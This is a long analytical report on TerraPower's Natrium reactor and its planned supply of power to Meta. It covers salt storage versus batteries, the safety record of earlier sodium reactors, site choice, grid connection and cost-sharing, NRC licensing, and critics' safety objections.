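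PacifiCorp's planning studies support the case for a utility using Natrium plants. Its 2021 plan modelled a Natrium plant that ran at 92.5% of its full yearly output and could change output by 8% a minute. Power Magazine reported that the preferred plan included another 1,000 MW of advanced nuclear power by 2040, and that the 2023 plan forecast a need for two more Natrium units by 2033. PacifiCorp was choosing whole plants, so its results don't isolate the value of the energy storage, and they depend on assumptions about a reactor that has never run.

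### Salt tanks and batteries

Meta could get the same peak from batteries, and could install them beside a data centre without waiting for a reactor. Recent prices for large grid batteries range very roughly from $100 to $250 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, with American projects towards the top. A battery that held one Natrium unit's 850 MWh would cost between about $85 million and $213 million. TerraPower sells its storage as part of the plant, so the battery's cost should be compared with the combined cost of the salt, the tanks, and the larger turbine, steam generators and cooling tower that the peak requires. If these add more than $213 million to the cost of a unit, batteries are cheaper even at the high price.

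The battery price also gives a rough test of whether storage is worth having. At $150 per kilowatt-hour, 850 MWh would cost about $128 million. To recover a tenth of this each year, an owner who shifted the full 850 MWh every day would have to earn about $41 per megawatt-hour shifted. Availability payments would lower that figure considerably.

Molten salt has two advantages over batteries. A well-insulated tank loses only a small part of its heat in a day, while a battery returns about 85% of the electricity that goes into it. The salt should also last much longer than batteries, which usually wear out within 15 to 20 years, though the tanks may not. TerraPower called molten salt storage "a mature and proven technology" because solar plants use it commercially, but a leaking salt tank shut down Crescent Dunes, a solar plant in Nevada, for about eight months from late 2016.

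The computers that train AI models can change their power demand sharply within seconds. A battery responds in less than a second, but a steam turbine that changes its output by 8% a minute is far too slow to follow. Meta would probably want some batteries with or without Natrium, which makes the salt store less valuable to it.

### Why the plant has two islands

TerraPower divides the plant into a nuclear island, which holds the reactor and all the sodium, and an energy island, which holds the tanks, steam generators and turbine. Power Magazine explained that only the salt system joins them. Valves near the wall of the reactor's auxiliary building mark the boundary. Berz and colleagues say the islands could be a kilometre or more apart.

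This arrangement is supposed to save money by shrinking the part of the plant that has to meet nuclear standards. Nuclear-grade equipment needs special suppliers, extra inspections and extensive records. TerraPower can build the energy island to ordinary industrial standards if nothing there affects the reactor's safety. In a draft evaluation of Kemmerer Unit 1, NRC staff (2025) wrote that the plant doesn't rely on the salt and steam systems to remove decay heat. If one of them failed, the reactor would reduce its power or shut down, and equipment on the nuclear island would cool it.

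The separation can also save time. In May 2025 the NRC let TerraPower start building the energy island at Kemmerer, ten months before it issued the reactor's construction permit. At sites where the reactor takes longest to complete, however, finishing the turbine hall early doesn't bring the first electricity any sooner, and the hall costs money while it sits unused.

Berz and colleagues said the separation would reduce construction costs but gave no figure. Natrium also needs extra equipment, whose cost reduces any saving. A pressurised-water reactor passes heat directly from the reactor coolant to the water that becomes steam. Natrium passes heat from the reactor's sodium to a second sodium loop, then to salt and then to water, and each step needs its own exchangers, pumps and pipes. The construction costs of Kemmerer Unit 1 will be the first real evidence of whether the plant is cheaper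 overall.

### How earlier sodium reactors have performed

Engineers have run sodium-cooled reactors since the 1950s, with very uneven results.

| Reactor | Country | Electrical capacity | Fuel | Years producing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II | United States | About 20 MWe | Metal | 1964–1994 |
| BN-600 | Russia | 600 MWe | Oxide | Since 1980 |
| Superphénix | France | 1,200 MWe | Oxide | 1986–1996, with long stoppages |
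| Monju | Japan | 280 MWe | Oxide | A few months in 1995 |
| BN-800 | Russia | About 880 MWe | Oxide | Since 2015 |

TerraPower bases its case on EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility, which it credits with a combined 40 reactor-years of operation. The Fast Flux Test Facility was a 400 MWt test reactor in Washington state that ran for about ten years and generated no electricity. Experience from the two reactors is valuable, especially on metal fuel, but both were government research reactors that didn't have to sell power at a competitive price.

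Superphénix is the worst precedent for a large plant. Over its lifetime, it produced less than a tenth of the electricity it could have made at full power. Sodium leaked from a fuel storage tank in 1987, air contaminated the sodium in the reactor in 1990, and snow brought down part of the turbine hall roof later that year. Legal and political disputes also kept it shut for long periods, and the French government closed it permanently soon after its best year.

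Monju did even worse. In December 1995, less than four months after it first supplied electricity, several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked from a pipe and caught fire. The sodium came from the clean loop and was not radioactive, but the operator's attempts to conceal the extent of the damage caused a national scandal. The reactor restarted in May 2010, and that August a 3.3-tonne fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. Japan decided to dismantle the plant in 2016. Natrium also has clean sodium loops, so it could have the same kind of leak.

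BN-600 gives the best reason for optimism. It has run for more than 45 years and has produced about three-quarters of its maximum possible output. Some of the lost output is due to refueling stops, which are more frequent than Natrium's would be. It had suffered 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires, but the operators isolated and repaired the damaged sections and carried on. Its larger successor, BN-800, entered commercial operation in 2016, and by 2022 its operators had filled the core with fuel made from uranium and plutonium oxides.

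The Russian record shows that a sodium reactor can work as a power station for decades, but it doesn't support PacifiCorp's assumption that a Natrium unit would average 92.5% of its maximum output. At that level, the unit would produce about 2.8 million MWh a year, compared with 2.3 million at BN-600's average. Planned refuelling would take 5.8% of the time on the schedule that Berz and colleagues assumed, so reaching 92.5% would leave only about six days a year for all other stoppages. Good water-cooled reactors manage this, but no sodium reactor of commercial size has done so over its lifetime.

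Earlier sodium power plants boiled water in steam generators where a thin metal wall separated the water from the sodium, and leaks through that wall caused repeated trouble, including at BN-600. Natrium avoids this problem by putting salt between the sodium and the water. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that the design "essentially eliminates the potential for sodium-water interaction".

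Several parts of Natrium have little or no operating record. No one has run a metal-fuelled, sodium-cooled reactor as large as 840 MWt, and all four of the larger power reactors in the table used oxide fuel. The committee also considered the seismic isolation system novel. The reactor rests on supports that reduce shaking in an earthquake, and the pipes must withstand movement between the reactor and the surrounding building. Natrium will be the first sodium reactor to replace a conventional containment structure with a series of separate barriers, a change that matters mainly for licensing.

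The sodium-to-salt heat exchanger is the most novel part of the heat path. The committee called it innovative but "one of the least mature elements of the plant". TerraPower is still studying how well the materials withstand both fluids, how much energy a reaction between them would release, and how to detect and isolate a leak. Japanese researchers have also identified the need for more research. Hidemasa Yamano described a three-year project, begun in 2022, to develop such an exchanger, a safety design for plants that use one, and a way to assess the chemical reaction.

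In February 2024, TerraPower chose Thermal Engineering International to supply the exchanger, so the design has moved beyond the laboratory. Solar plants have shown that salt tanks can work, and the BN-600 reactor has shown that sodium loops can too, but neither has tested the two together. Meta's first two units would need eight of these exchangers in total. If those at Kemmerer Unit 1 leak or corrode, TerraPower may have to redesign the part while building the next plants.

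## Choosing a site and getting the power to Meta

In January 2026 Meta and TerraPower said they aimed to identify a site for the first two units "in the coming months". As of 2 December, they do not appear to have named one. James (2026), in *An unprecedented amount of power*, reported a major nuclear announcement in Kentucky in October, but the report's summary mentions neither company.

TerraPower cannot finish a licence application or give Meta a reliable cost estimate until it has a site. In Power Magazine's *TerraPower Eyes Utah for Second Commercial Natrium Reactor* (2025), Levesque said he expected news about the second to fifth reactors before the end of 2025. The Meta deal came nine days after the year ended and did not name a location.

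The delay is already tightening the schedule. News From The States' *TerraPower breaks ground on a rarity* (2026) put the time from choosing Kemmerer to supplying power at almost exactly ten years, if construction goes to plan. A site chosen in January 2027 would leave between five and six years for a first unit in 2032. A second plant of the same design should take less time, but to meet that date it would have to go from site selection to supplying power almost twice as fast as Kemmerer.

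### What a site needs

Engineers drill into the ground to find out whether it can carry a heavy building and how it would shake in an earthquake. Natrium's seismic isolation would not help much if a fault broke the surface under the reactor. The NRC reviews these findings along with the design.

The plant also needs a dependable source of water. Each unit gets rid of about 495 MW of waste heat through a cooling tower, mostly by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so two units would use at most 36,000 tonnes a day, roughly what 115,000 Americans use at home. A typical water-cooled reactor would need about 50% more water for the same electricity, which gives Natrium an advantage in the dry western states.

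The local grid must be able to carry up to 1,000 MW from the two reactors at peak output. The site also needs roads, railways or rivers that can carry very large reactor components. Land is less of a problem, since the plant at Kemmerer covers only about 60 acres.

State law rules out some places. Meta has a large data centre at Prineville, Oregon, but since 1980 the state has allowed new nuclear plants only if its voters approve and the country has a permanent waste repository, which it currently lacks.

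Local opposition can also stop a project. Levesque told Michigan Public that communities now compete for nuclear plants (*Wyoming celebrates 'nuclear renaissance' as feds approve license for a new reactor*, 2026). Kemmerer competed for its plant, but WyoFile reported significant opposition to two other nuclear proposals in Wyoming. One came from Radiant, which wanted to build a factory in Bar Nunn for very small reactors and moved its plans to Tennessee.

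### How TerraPower chose Kemmerer

In June 2021, TerraPower, PacifiCorp and Wyoming's governor announced that the Natrium demonstration plant would be built at a retiring coal plant in the state, which gave TerraPower a short list for its first site search. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower's Natrium demo is headed to Wyoming* (2021), PacifiCorp had four coal plants there: Naughton near Kemmerer, Jim Bridger near Rock Springs, Dave Johnston at Glenrock and Wyodak near Gillette. All four had power lines and experienced workers.

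ENR listed the main criteria as existing infrastructure, the site's physical characteristics, community support and the ability to get an NRC licence. The physical criteria probably counted against Wyodak, which cools its steam with air because water is scarce around Gillette. TerraPower also spent several months meeting residents and local leaders.

On 16 November 2021 the companies chose Kemmerer, a city of 2,600 people according to *Bill Gates-backed nuclear venture will launch first project near Wyoming coal plant* (Gruver, 2021). The 1,120-acre site is about three miles from the Naughton plant. It lies between the wind farms of eastern Wyoming and the cities around Salt Lake City, and the president of PacifiCorp's local utility called it "perfect for grid support" (Power Magazine). A Natrium plant there could store heat while the wind blew and send more power to the cities in the evening.

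PacifiCorp had planned to retire Naughton's two remaining coal units in 2025, but has since decided to convert generators there to natural gas, which will preserve about 100 jobs. The conversion helps the town, but it weakens the case for putting reactors at coal sites, because an old plant that stays open keeps using its grid connection. Levesque said owners across the country were keeping such plants open longer, so TerraPower was looking more at undeveloped land. Those sites may need new power lines and water supplies.

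The search for a site in Wyoming took less than six months. The one for the Meta project covers the whole country, and the site has to suit a second company, so the search could take longer.

### Where the first two units might go

TerraPower has shown interest in several places, but none of them is a site for Meta.

| Place | TerraPower's involvement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | Named as a possibility after the Meta deal | No decision |
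| Utah | Non-binding agreement with the state and a land developer, August 2025 | No site announced |
| Kansas | Agreement with the state and the utility Evergy, September 2025 | Several communities interested, no site announced |
| PacifiCorp's territory | Study of up to five more units, announced in October 2022 | No order announced |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | City is lobbying for a second plant | No commitment |

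Cheyenne has the clearest connection to the agreement. Meta owns 900 acres there and is building a large data centre. TerraPower's Andrew Richards said that a site near the data centre would be "favorable", but that the companies were looking all over the country (Madison, 2026, *TerraPower-Meta Deal Could Bring Advanced Nuclear Plant To Cheyenne*). The mayor liked the idea. Betsey Hale, who runs the local economic development organisation, was less sure that residents would like it, and pointed to Radiant's experience.

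TerraPower (2025) and its partners aimed to have preliminary recommendations for sites in Utah by the end of 2025, but do not appear to have published any. Utah would suit Meta in some ways, because the company has a data centre at Eagle Mountain and a recent state law lets customers that need at least 100 MW sign contracts with alternative suppliers. Erblat and Merzbach (2026) reported in December that Utah was one of three possible hosts for a federal nuclear campus. Utah proposed its campus for enriching and recycling fuel and storing waste, and no public information connects it to Natrium.

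The Kansas agreement covers Evergy's service territory, and TerraPower (2025) said the possible plant would support Evergy's customers. A state spokesperson told Axios that any location would probably be announced in 2026 (*Kansas could get next-gen nuclear power*, 2025). Lawrence Journal-World's *De Soto expresses interest in nuclear power* (2026) reported that De Soto, Hutchinson and two counties had sent letters of interest or support by the end of April.

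Tony's Kansas City's *AI Could Power Kansas Nuke Energy* (2026), a blog post, quoted a local newspaper report that a state regulatory official did not consider new nuclear plants currently viable for Kansas utilities. The newspaper added that a plant might still go ahead if AI companies paid. Meta could be such a customer, since it has a data centre just across the border in Kansas City, Missouri, but no one has announced a deal.

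PacifiCorp's further units are even less certain. Its 2023 forecast that it would need two more Natrium plants was a planning result and does not commit the utility to buying them. If PacifiCorp did buy them, they would serve its customers in general unless Meta signed a separate contract.

### Buying power without a direct wire

Electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace it from one reactor to one data centre. The grid operator keeps total supply equal to total demand, and contracts determine who pays whom. Meta can therefore buy a plant's output in three different ways.

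It could put the plant beside the data centre and connect the two directly, which would require the shortest power line. Levesque suggested that some projects could start off the grid and connect later. But an off-grid data centre would need its own backup power for the weeks when one of the two reactors was refuelling.

If the plant is elsewhere on the same regional grid, Meta can buy its output under a power purchase agreement and draw the same amount from the grid at the data centre. The plant then adds supply to the grid that Meta's servers strain. Meta has to pay for transmission, and the grid operator has to be sure that the lines between the plant and the data centre can carry the power.

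A financial contract works at any distance because it moves only money. Suppose Meta guarantees TerraPower $90 per megawatt-hour. If the plant sells its power locally for $60, Meta pays the missing $30. If the local price is $110, TerraPower pays Meta $20. Meta buys the electricity it actually uses from its usual supplier, so its total cost is:

agreed price + (price at the data centre − price at the plant)

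If the market price of power is the same at the plant and the data centre, Meta pays $90, whatever that price is. If power costs $60 at the plant and $120 at the data centre, Meta pays $150. A financial contract could help TerraPower get a loan, but it would not protect Meta from a local shortage.

### Why a western plant could not supply Ohio

The mainland United States has three main grids, which cover the east, the west and most of Texas. Cheyenne, Kemmerer and Utah are on the western grid, while Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio is on the eastern one. These two grids are not synchronized, so power can cross between them only at a few converter stations with a total capacity of about 1,300 MW. The first two Natrium units would use more than half of that capacity, and their power would still have to travel roughly 1,000 miles on other companies' lines.

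A Kansas plant would be on the eastern grid, but in a different region from Ohio. Its power would have to cross a third operator's territory to reach PJM, the regional grid that serves Prometheus. That is physically possible but would require transmission rights over a long route.

Meta said its January projects would deliver power to "the grids that support our operations", including Prometheus. The Vistra plants and Oklo's planned Ohio campus are in PJM, so the statement could be accurate even if TerraPower built in the west. Two reactors there could physically serve Meta in Cheyenne or Eagle Mountain, but could serve Ohio only through a financial contract.

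### The wait for a grid connection

Before a large plant can connect, the grid operator or local utility has to study how it would affect the grid. Engineers model the grid with the new plant at full output and simulate failures, such as the loss of a nearby line. If another line would overload, the operator works out what upgrades are needed and how much the developer must pay. Many projects wait in the same queue, and when one drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it.

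Levesque told Power Magazine that at some sites connecting to the grid was "more complicated and more lengthy than the advanced nuclear project". A reactor developer has a reason to blame the grid, and his own first plant is taking ten years, but the waits for a connection are long. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from connection request to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Most of the projects were wind, solar and battery projects, which take much less time to build than a reactor.

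If TerraPower applied for a grid connection in early 2027 and waited five years, its first Meta unit could connect in early 2032. The queue would not necessarily delay the plant, since construction would take most of that time anyway, but the schedule would leave little time to build a major new power line. PacifiCorp is building a line only 45 miles long near Meta's data centre in Utah, and does not expect to finish it until March 2028.

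TerraPower could shorten the wait by taking over a retiring plant's grid connection, where the rules allow it, or by requesting a smaller connection. The pair of reactors needs 1,000 MW of grid capacity to export its full peak output, but only 690 MW to export its steady output, which is what Meta mainly needs. A request from TerraPower for a connection of either size would be a good early sign of progress, especially if the company had also bought land and begun drilling.

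### What powers Meta until 2032

Much of the new supply for Meta's data centres will come from natural gas. The best example is Hyperion, which Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Spencer (2026), in *Meta Wants To Build A $50 Billion Data Center In Louisiana*, put its eventual size at 5 GW. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants, totalling 2,262 MW, to supply it. Entergy expects the plants to start in 2028 and 2029, several years before Natrium could.

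Vistra's Ohio reactors, whose power Meta is buying, already supply PJM, so the purchase changes who pays for their output but does not increase it. The uprates will add some capacity starting in the early 2030s. Until then, other plants will have to generate the extra electricity that Prometheus uses.

This also limits the harm a late reactor could do to Meta. Its data centres will already have other power, and Natrium would serve later growth or replace gas. Meta can therefore wait, which helps TerraPower if the schedule slips but gives Meta less reason to rescue the project.

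### Whether other customers pay

Meta says it pays the full cost of its data centres' energy. This claim has some support in Cheyenne, where the mayor says the local utility's terms make data centres pay 100% of the cost of their impact on the electrical system. Since July 2025, Ohio's regulators have required large new data centres around New Albany to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

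The evidence on grid upgrades is less favourable elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that in 2024 utilities in seven PJM states, including Ohio, passed about $4.3 billion of data centre connection costs on to all their customers. In Louisiana, Entergy's plan spread the roughly $550 million cost of a transmission line across its customers. Meta's contract there lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for at least 30, so other customers could be left paying for the plants if Meta leaves. Entergy argued that Meta's contribution to shared costs would benefit everyone.

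Reserve capacity is a bigger problem for Meta's claim, because every customer's supplier shares the cost of PJM's availability payments. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for 2025/26. The price rose by about $240 per megawatt per day that year. If a supplier passed this on in full, a household drawing 2 kW at peak times would pay about $175 more a year. Meta can therefore raise other customers' bills even if it pays its own in full, though it is one of many companies building data centres in PJM.

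Large customers do not always raise electricity prices, because they help pay for existing lines and power stations. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Sharing costs this way works best where the grid has spare capacity, which PJM is running out of. Meta's statement is plausible for the energy the company buys, but too broad when applied to grid upgrades and reserve capacity.

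Putting the reactors beside a data centre would still leave open the question of who pays for the grid. When Amazon arranged to take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utility companies objected that this could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers, because the data centre would still benefit from the grid. Federal regulators rejected the expanded arrangement in November 2024. The same question would arise with a pair of Natrium reactors in Cheyenne whenever one stopped to refuel and Meta had to draw on the grid.

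## Getting the licences and answering the safety objections

Once TerraPower has a site for the first two units, it needs a construction permit from the NRC and, later, an operating licence. It already holds a construction permit for Kemmerer Unit 1 but has not yet applied for that reactor's operating licence.

### How Kemmerer got its construction permit

In June 2021 TerraPower told the NRC that it hoped to apply for the construction permit in August 2023 and the operating licence in March 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower circles 2023 for Natrium construction permit*, the company preferred two separate applications to a combined one because it could start building earlier that way. A developer that applies separately gets its construction permit with a preliminary design and finishes the detailed engineering during construction.

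TerraPower met with the NRC more than 60 times before it applied, according to *Licensing of the Natrium® Reactor and Construction Update* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of regulatory affairs. In October 2023 the company asked for a readiness assessment, in which NRC staff read a draft application and point out gaps. The staff replied in March 2024 with the *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1* (NRC, 2024), which contained more than 40 pages of comments, as Nuclear News reported. TerraPower filed its 14,000-page application on 28 March, seven months later than planned.

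NRC staff took eight weeks to check that the application was complete. They formally accepted it for review ("docketed" it) on 21 May 2024 and planned to finish their safety evaluation by August 2026. In February 2025 they completed a draft that still had open items. That July they brought the deadline for the final version forward to the end of 2025, and on 1 December the NRC announced that the staff had found no safety reason to refuse the permit (NRC, 2025).

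Opponents could have asked to intervene and argue their case at a contested hearing, but nobody did, according to *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, a paper by the NRC's acting head of operations (King, 2025). The law requires a hearing anyway, so the five commissioners held one in writing. They asked nine questions and judged whether the staff's review was adequate, without repeating it. On 4 March 2026 they voted to grant the permit.

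TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026) gives the length of the review as 18 months, but this counts only the time from docketing to the final safety evaluation. The whole process took just over 23 months from application to vote, which is the better figure for planning another plant.

### What the permit leaves open

Before granting a permit, the commissioners had to find that TerraPower had described the plant's main safety features and that the missing details could reasonably wait. They also had to find that it had a research programme for any unproven safety features and would probably settle the remaining safety questions before construction ended. Finally, they needed reasonable assurance that the plant could run at Kemmerer without undue risk to the public.

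The commissioners wrote in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower could have asked the NRC to approve particular features at this stage, but did not. It is therefore building at its own risk, because the NRC could still demand changes to equipment already in place.

TerraPower has to apply separately for the operating licence, and Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reported that this will require another full review. The NRC will examine the final design, test results, operator training, and security and emergency plans. Wilson gave March 2028 as the target for the application, two years later than planned in 2021. If the NRC takes as long as it did over the construction permit, it will decide around February 2030, the year TerraPower wants to load fuel.

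*Regulatory Engagement Plan for the Kemmerer Unit 1 Operating License Application* (Wilson, 2025) lists what TerraPower intended to bring to the NRC before applying, with approximate dates.

| Subject | What TerraPower planned to present | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Design and testing plan for the supports under the reactor | Early 2026 |
| Fire | Overall strategy, including the fire brigade | Early 2026 |
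| Sodium and salt | Tests of how they react, and features to keep them apart | Spring 2026 |
| Passive air cooling | Plan for checking the computer models | Spring 2026 |
| Research programme | Results, and how they changed the design | Early 2027 |
| Fuel | Results of qualification tests | Spring 2027 |

A delay to the last two items would be the most worrying, since TerraPower can hardly submit a final safety case without the results.

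### What a second plant can reuse

TerraPower can reuse much of its technical work for Meta's units. The NRC has approved 15 of the company's topical reports, each of which settles a method or design question that can come up in several applications. They cover subjects such as the reactor's basic design criteria and how to calculate the release of radioactive material in an accident. NRC staff attached conditions to these reports, and TerraPower would have to show that each new plant met them.

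The NRC's reviewers are also now familiar with the design. Agency spokesman Scott Burnell told Power Magazine that lessons from Kemmerer could make reviews of further TerraPower applications more efficient. He cited Kairos Power, another reactor developer, whose second construction permit review took several months less than its first.

Much of the rest of the licensing work depends on the site. For each new location, the NRC has to consider earthquakes, floods, extreme weather, the nearby population, and hazards such as airports and industrial plants. It also has to prepare an environmental review, compare alternative sites, and consult state agencies and Native American tribes. Kemmerer also needed a construction and operating permit from Wyoming, and other states have their own procedures.

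The first two units also differ from Kemmerer in being a pair. On 12 March 2026, eight days after the Commission's vote, TerraPower sent the NRC a report on a standard two-reactor plant and asked it to confirm that the reactors could safely share some equipment and that future applications could rely on the report. In the NRC's *Natrium Generic Dual Unit Topical Report, Revision 0 Audit Plan*, dated July, the staff asked whether an electrical fire could spread from one unit's safety equipment to the other's. They also asked how the units would share power supplies and radiation monitors, and whether linking their salt tanks would make some accidents more likely or more serious.

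This report is the most relevant licensing work so far for Meta's two reactors, though TerraPower did not write it for any particular customer. If the NRC approves it, TerraPower will have settled part of the application before it has a site.

Reuse also carries a risk. If TerraPower applies for Meta's units before Kemmerer has its operating licence, it will be copying a design that the NRC has not approved. A problem found at Kemmerer could then force changes at three reactors.

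### The new deadlines

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency now aims to meet this deadline for advanced reactors, Jeremy Groom, one of its acting directors, said in News Letter Journal's *TerraPower passes final safety evaluation for permit*. Trump also called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, so Meta's units may face different rules from those applied to Kemmerer.

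Other changes are already in effect. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have been able to pay the NRC a lower hourly rate for reviews. The environmental statement for Kemmerer was about a third of the usual length. King wrote that the staff would keep limiting legal review to the riskiest parts of an application. In October 2026, the NRC finalised time limits for contested hearings.

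Those limits could matter to Meta, because a plant near a town that already dislikes data centres may attract opponents. X-energy and the chemical company Dow faced a contested hearing over the four reactors they plan in Texas. The NRC still approved their construction permit in November 2026 after less than 18 months, a record for a contested case according to *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* (Martucci, 2026). This was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). An 18-month review of Meta's pair therefore looks realistic if TerraPower submits a complete application.

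A 2019 law also required the NRC to create an optional licensing route for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. TerraPower could use it for Meta's units, but could probably reuse more of its Kemmerer work by following the route it used there.

### Sodium fires

Edwin Lyman, a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is Natrium's most prominent technical critic. He set out his main objections in the group's *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), including that the coolant can catch fire.

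The NRC accepts that sodium fires are a serious hazard. Sodium also reacts with concrete, so a leak onto a bare floor is dangerous, and firefighters cannot use water on it. The agency's staff listed sodium fires among the main uncertainties in the design. They were concerned about leaks from pipes and vessels, and about moving used fuel out of sodium and into water for storage.

The commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were good enough for such a plant. TerraPower and the staff both said they were, at least for a construction permit. The staff added that the detailed precautions would depend on the final design. TerraPower plans to put two barriers between sodium and air where they would reduce the risk most, such as around the reactor, where the guard vessel provides the second barrier.

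The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted more information before the plant operates, including models of how a fire would spread and details of the barriers to contain it. Russia's BN-600 reactor has survived 14 sodium fires, so a fire need not destroy a plant. TerraPower still has to show that a fire in one part of the Kemmerer plant could not disable the equipment that cools the reactor.

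Sodium can also react with the molten salt in the heat exchangers. TerraPower intends to design the exchangers so that the two cannot mix, or to show that only a negligible amount could. The NRC staff proposed a permit condition requiring the company to report every year on its research on this issue, so that the staff could spot problems before the operating licence review.

### A sudden rise in power

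Lyman also warned that the reactor has "inherent instabilities" that could cause a rapid, uncontrolled increase in power if the sodium boils or drains away.

In an ordinary reactor, the chain reaction dies down if the water boils off. A fast reactor lacks this protection because it doesn't rely on slow neutrons. If sodium boils in the middle of the core, the neutrons there lose less energy in collisions, each fission releases slightly more new neutrons on average, and the power can rise. If it boils near the edge, more neutrons escape and the power tends to fall. The overall effect depends on the size of the core, its fuel and where the boiling starts.

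Designers of earlier sodium reactors also considered a worse accident, in which fuel melts and collects in a more compact shape. The chain reaction could then speed up violently and force sodium out of the reactor vessel. Engineers call this a hypothetical core disruptive accident.

TerraPower first answers that the sodium should never get close to boiling, since it leaves the core about 370°C below its boiling point. If the core starts to overheat, either of two independent systems can release the control rods, which fall into the core under gravity. If the rods stick, motors can drive them in.

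TerraPower also calculated what would happen if the control rods did not respond and the reactor had to rely on the natural fall in power seen in the EBR-II tests. It combined a failed shutdown with either the withdrawal of one control rod or a loss of power to the main pumps. In these preliminary calculations, some fuel pins broke, but the sodium did not boil and the fuel did not melt.

TerraPower acknowledged that the fuel might melt or the sodium boil if several control rods came out together or both pumps seized. It plans to add an interlock that stops more than one rod from being withdrawn, and to leave a path for sodium to flow through a seized pump. The interlock is not currently classed as safety equipment, which has to meet stricter standards, but TerraPower said it would reconsider this before applying for the operating licence.

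TerraPower leaves core disruptive accidents out of its safety case because it considers them too unlikely. Its licensing method permits higher radiation doses for rarer accidents and sets no fixed limit for those expected less than once in two million years. The company promised to examine some of these rarer accidents, down to those expected about once in ten million years. The frequency estimates call for caution because they come from a probabilistic model of a reactor that has never run.

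The committee accepted the method for the construction permit and agreed that metal fuel makes a violent surge less likely than oxide fuel does. But it asked TerraPower to calculate the uncertainties, which the application did not discuss. How strongly the core responds to heat depends on how its fuel rods bend, and a simple model may miss differences between parts of the core.

Lyman called the plant a "Cowboy Chernobyl". The comparison is misleading about how the reactor's power would respond to heating. Chernobyl's reactor contained boiling water under high pressure, and more boiling tended to increase its power. Natrium's sodium coolant is at low pressure and hundreds of degrees below boiling, and heating should, overall, reduce the reactor's power. TerraPower has good evidence that this would happen in milder accidents, but has yet to prove it for the most severe ones.

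### No conventional containment building

Most American power reactors sit inside a thick concrete or steel containment building, meant to hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. Natrium instead uses functional containment, in which the reactor vessel, the guard vessel and other barriers each hold back some of the radioactive material. TerraPower calculates how much could get past all of them. The essential barriers have to meet safety standards, but some of the outer ones don't have to. According to the committee, the permitted leak rates are higher than in earlier sodium reactors.

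TerraPower argues that the low pressure leaves little force to push radioactive material out. That is reasonable for most accidents, but a violent power surge would supply that force. The committee cited a 2022 study that assumed such an accident would throw 350 kg of sodium into the containment. TerraPower's case for omitting a conventional containment building therefore depends on ruling out a core disruptive accident.

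Lyman pointed out that NRC staff "did not come to a final determination" on whether functional containment was adequate. He argued that adding a conventional containment building would be "utterly impractical" once construction had begun. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify the design at the operating licence stage.

This is Lyman's best objection. The NRC has allowed construction to start while an important safety question is still open, and an adverse answer in 2029 would come after TerraPower and the government had spent billions of dollars. The NRC could ask for smaller changes, such as tighter seals or a lower power limit, but it would be under great pressure not to demand a new building. Meta's safest course would be to wait for the NRC's answer before pouring concrete for its own reactors, but waiting would make a 2032 start difficult.

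### Whether the review was too fast

Lyman argued that the staff could finish nine months early only by "sweeping serious unresolved safety issues under the rug" or postponing them. He blamed political pressure from Congress and the White House. King wrote that Trump's order did not formally cover the Kemmerer review, but he presented the early finish as a response to it.

The staff also had better reasons for moving quickly. They had discussed the design with TerraPower for years, had a dedicated team, and settled many questions through audits instead of formal letters. The independent advisory committee also supported the permit. King's account of the legal review is less reassuring, because the agency's lawyers did not look at some chapters.

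Lyman is right that the staff postponed difficult questions, but the two-step process has long allowed this. The operating licence review will test his criticism better, because the NRC cannot postpone them again. If it keeps that review to 18 months even when test results are late or unclear, his concern will be much more convincing.

According to Common Dreams, he also argues that regulators are relaxing other requirements for small reactors in ways that could cancel out the benefits of passive safety. TerraPower's plan for the operating licence includes possible exemptions from security and control-room staffing rules. One would let the plant operate without a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps operators diagnose an emergency. The plant's emergency planning zone extends only a quarter of a mile, compared with about ten miles at large American reactors. The smaller zone would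 make it easier to build near a data centre, but its size relies on the same accident calculations as the containment design.

### Waste and weapons

Any reactor produces radioactive fragments of split atoms in proportion to the heat it generates. A Natrium unit running 92.5% of the time would produce about 300 kg of them a year, compared with about 400 kg from a water-cooled plant making the same electricity at 31% efficiency. The reduction is useful but modest, and the United States still has no permanent place to put the waste.

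Natrium's used fuel would also need extra treatment before burial. The sodium inside each pin reacts with water and would probably have to be removed or neutralised. The Energy Department began treating EBR-II's fuel for this reason in 1996 and had not finished nearly 30 years later.

Lyman also considers Kemmerer a threat to international security, according to Energy Central's *UCS debunks the Gates sodium-cooled fast reactor*. The fuel is one reason for concern. Of the work needed to enrich uranium to 90%, a typical level for weapons, about two-thirds is done by the time it reaches the 5% used in ordinary fuel, and roughly nine-tenths by just under 20%. International inspectors treat 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel as a significant quantity, and about 380 kg of the richest HALEU contains that much.

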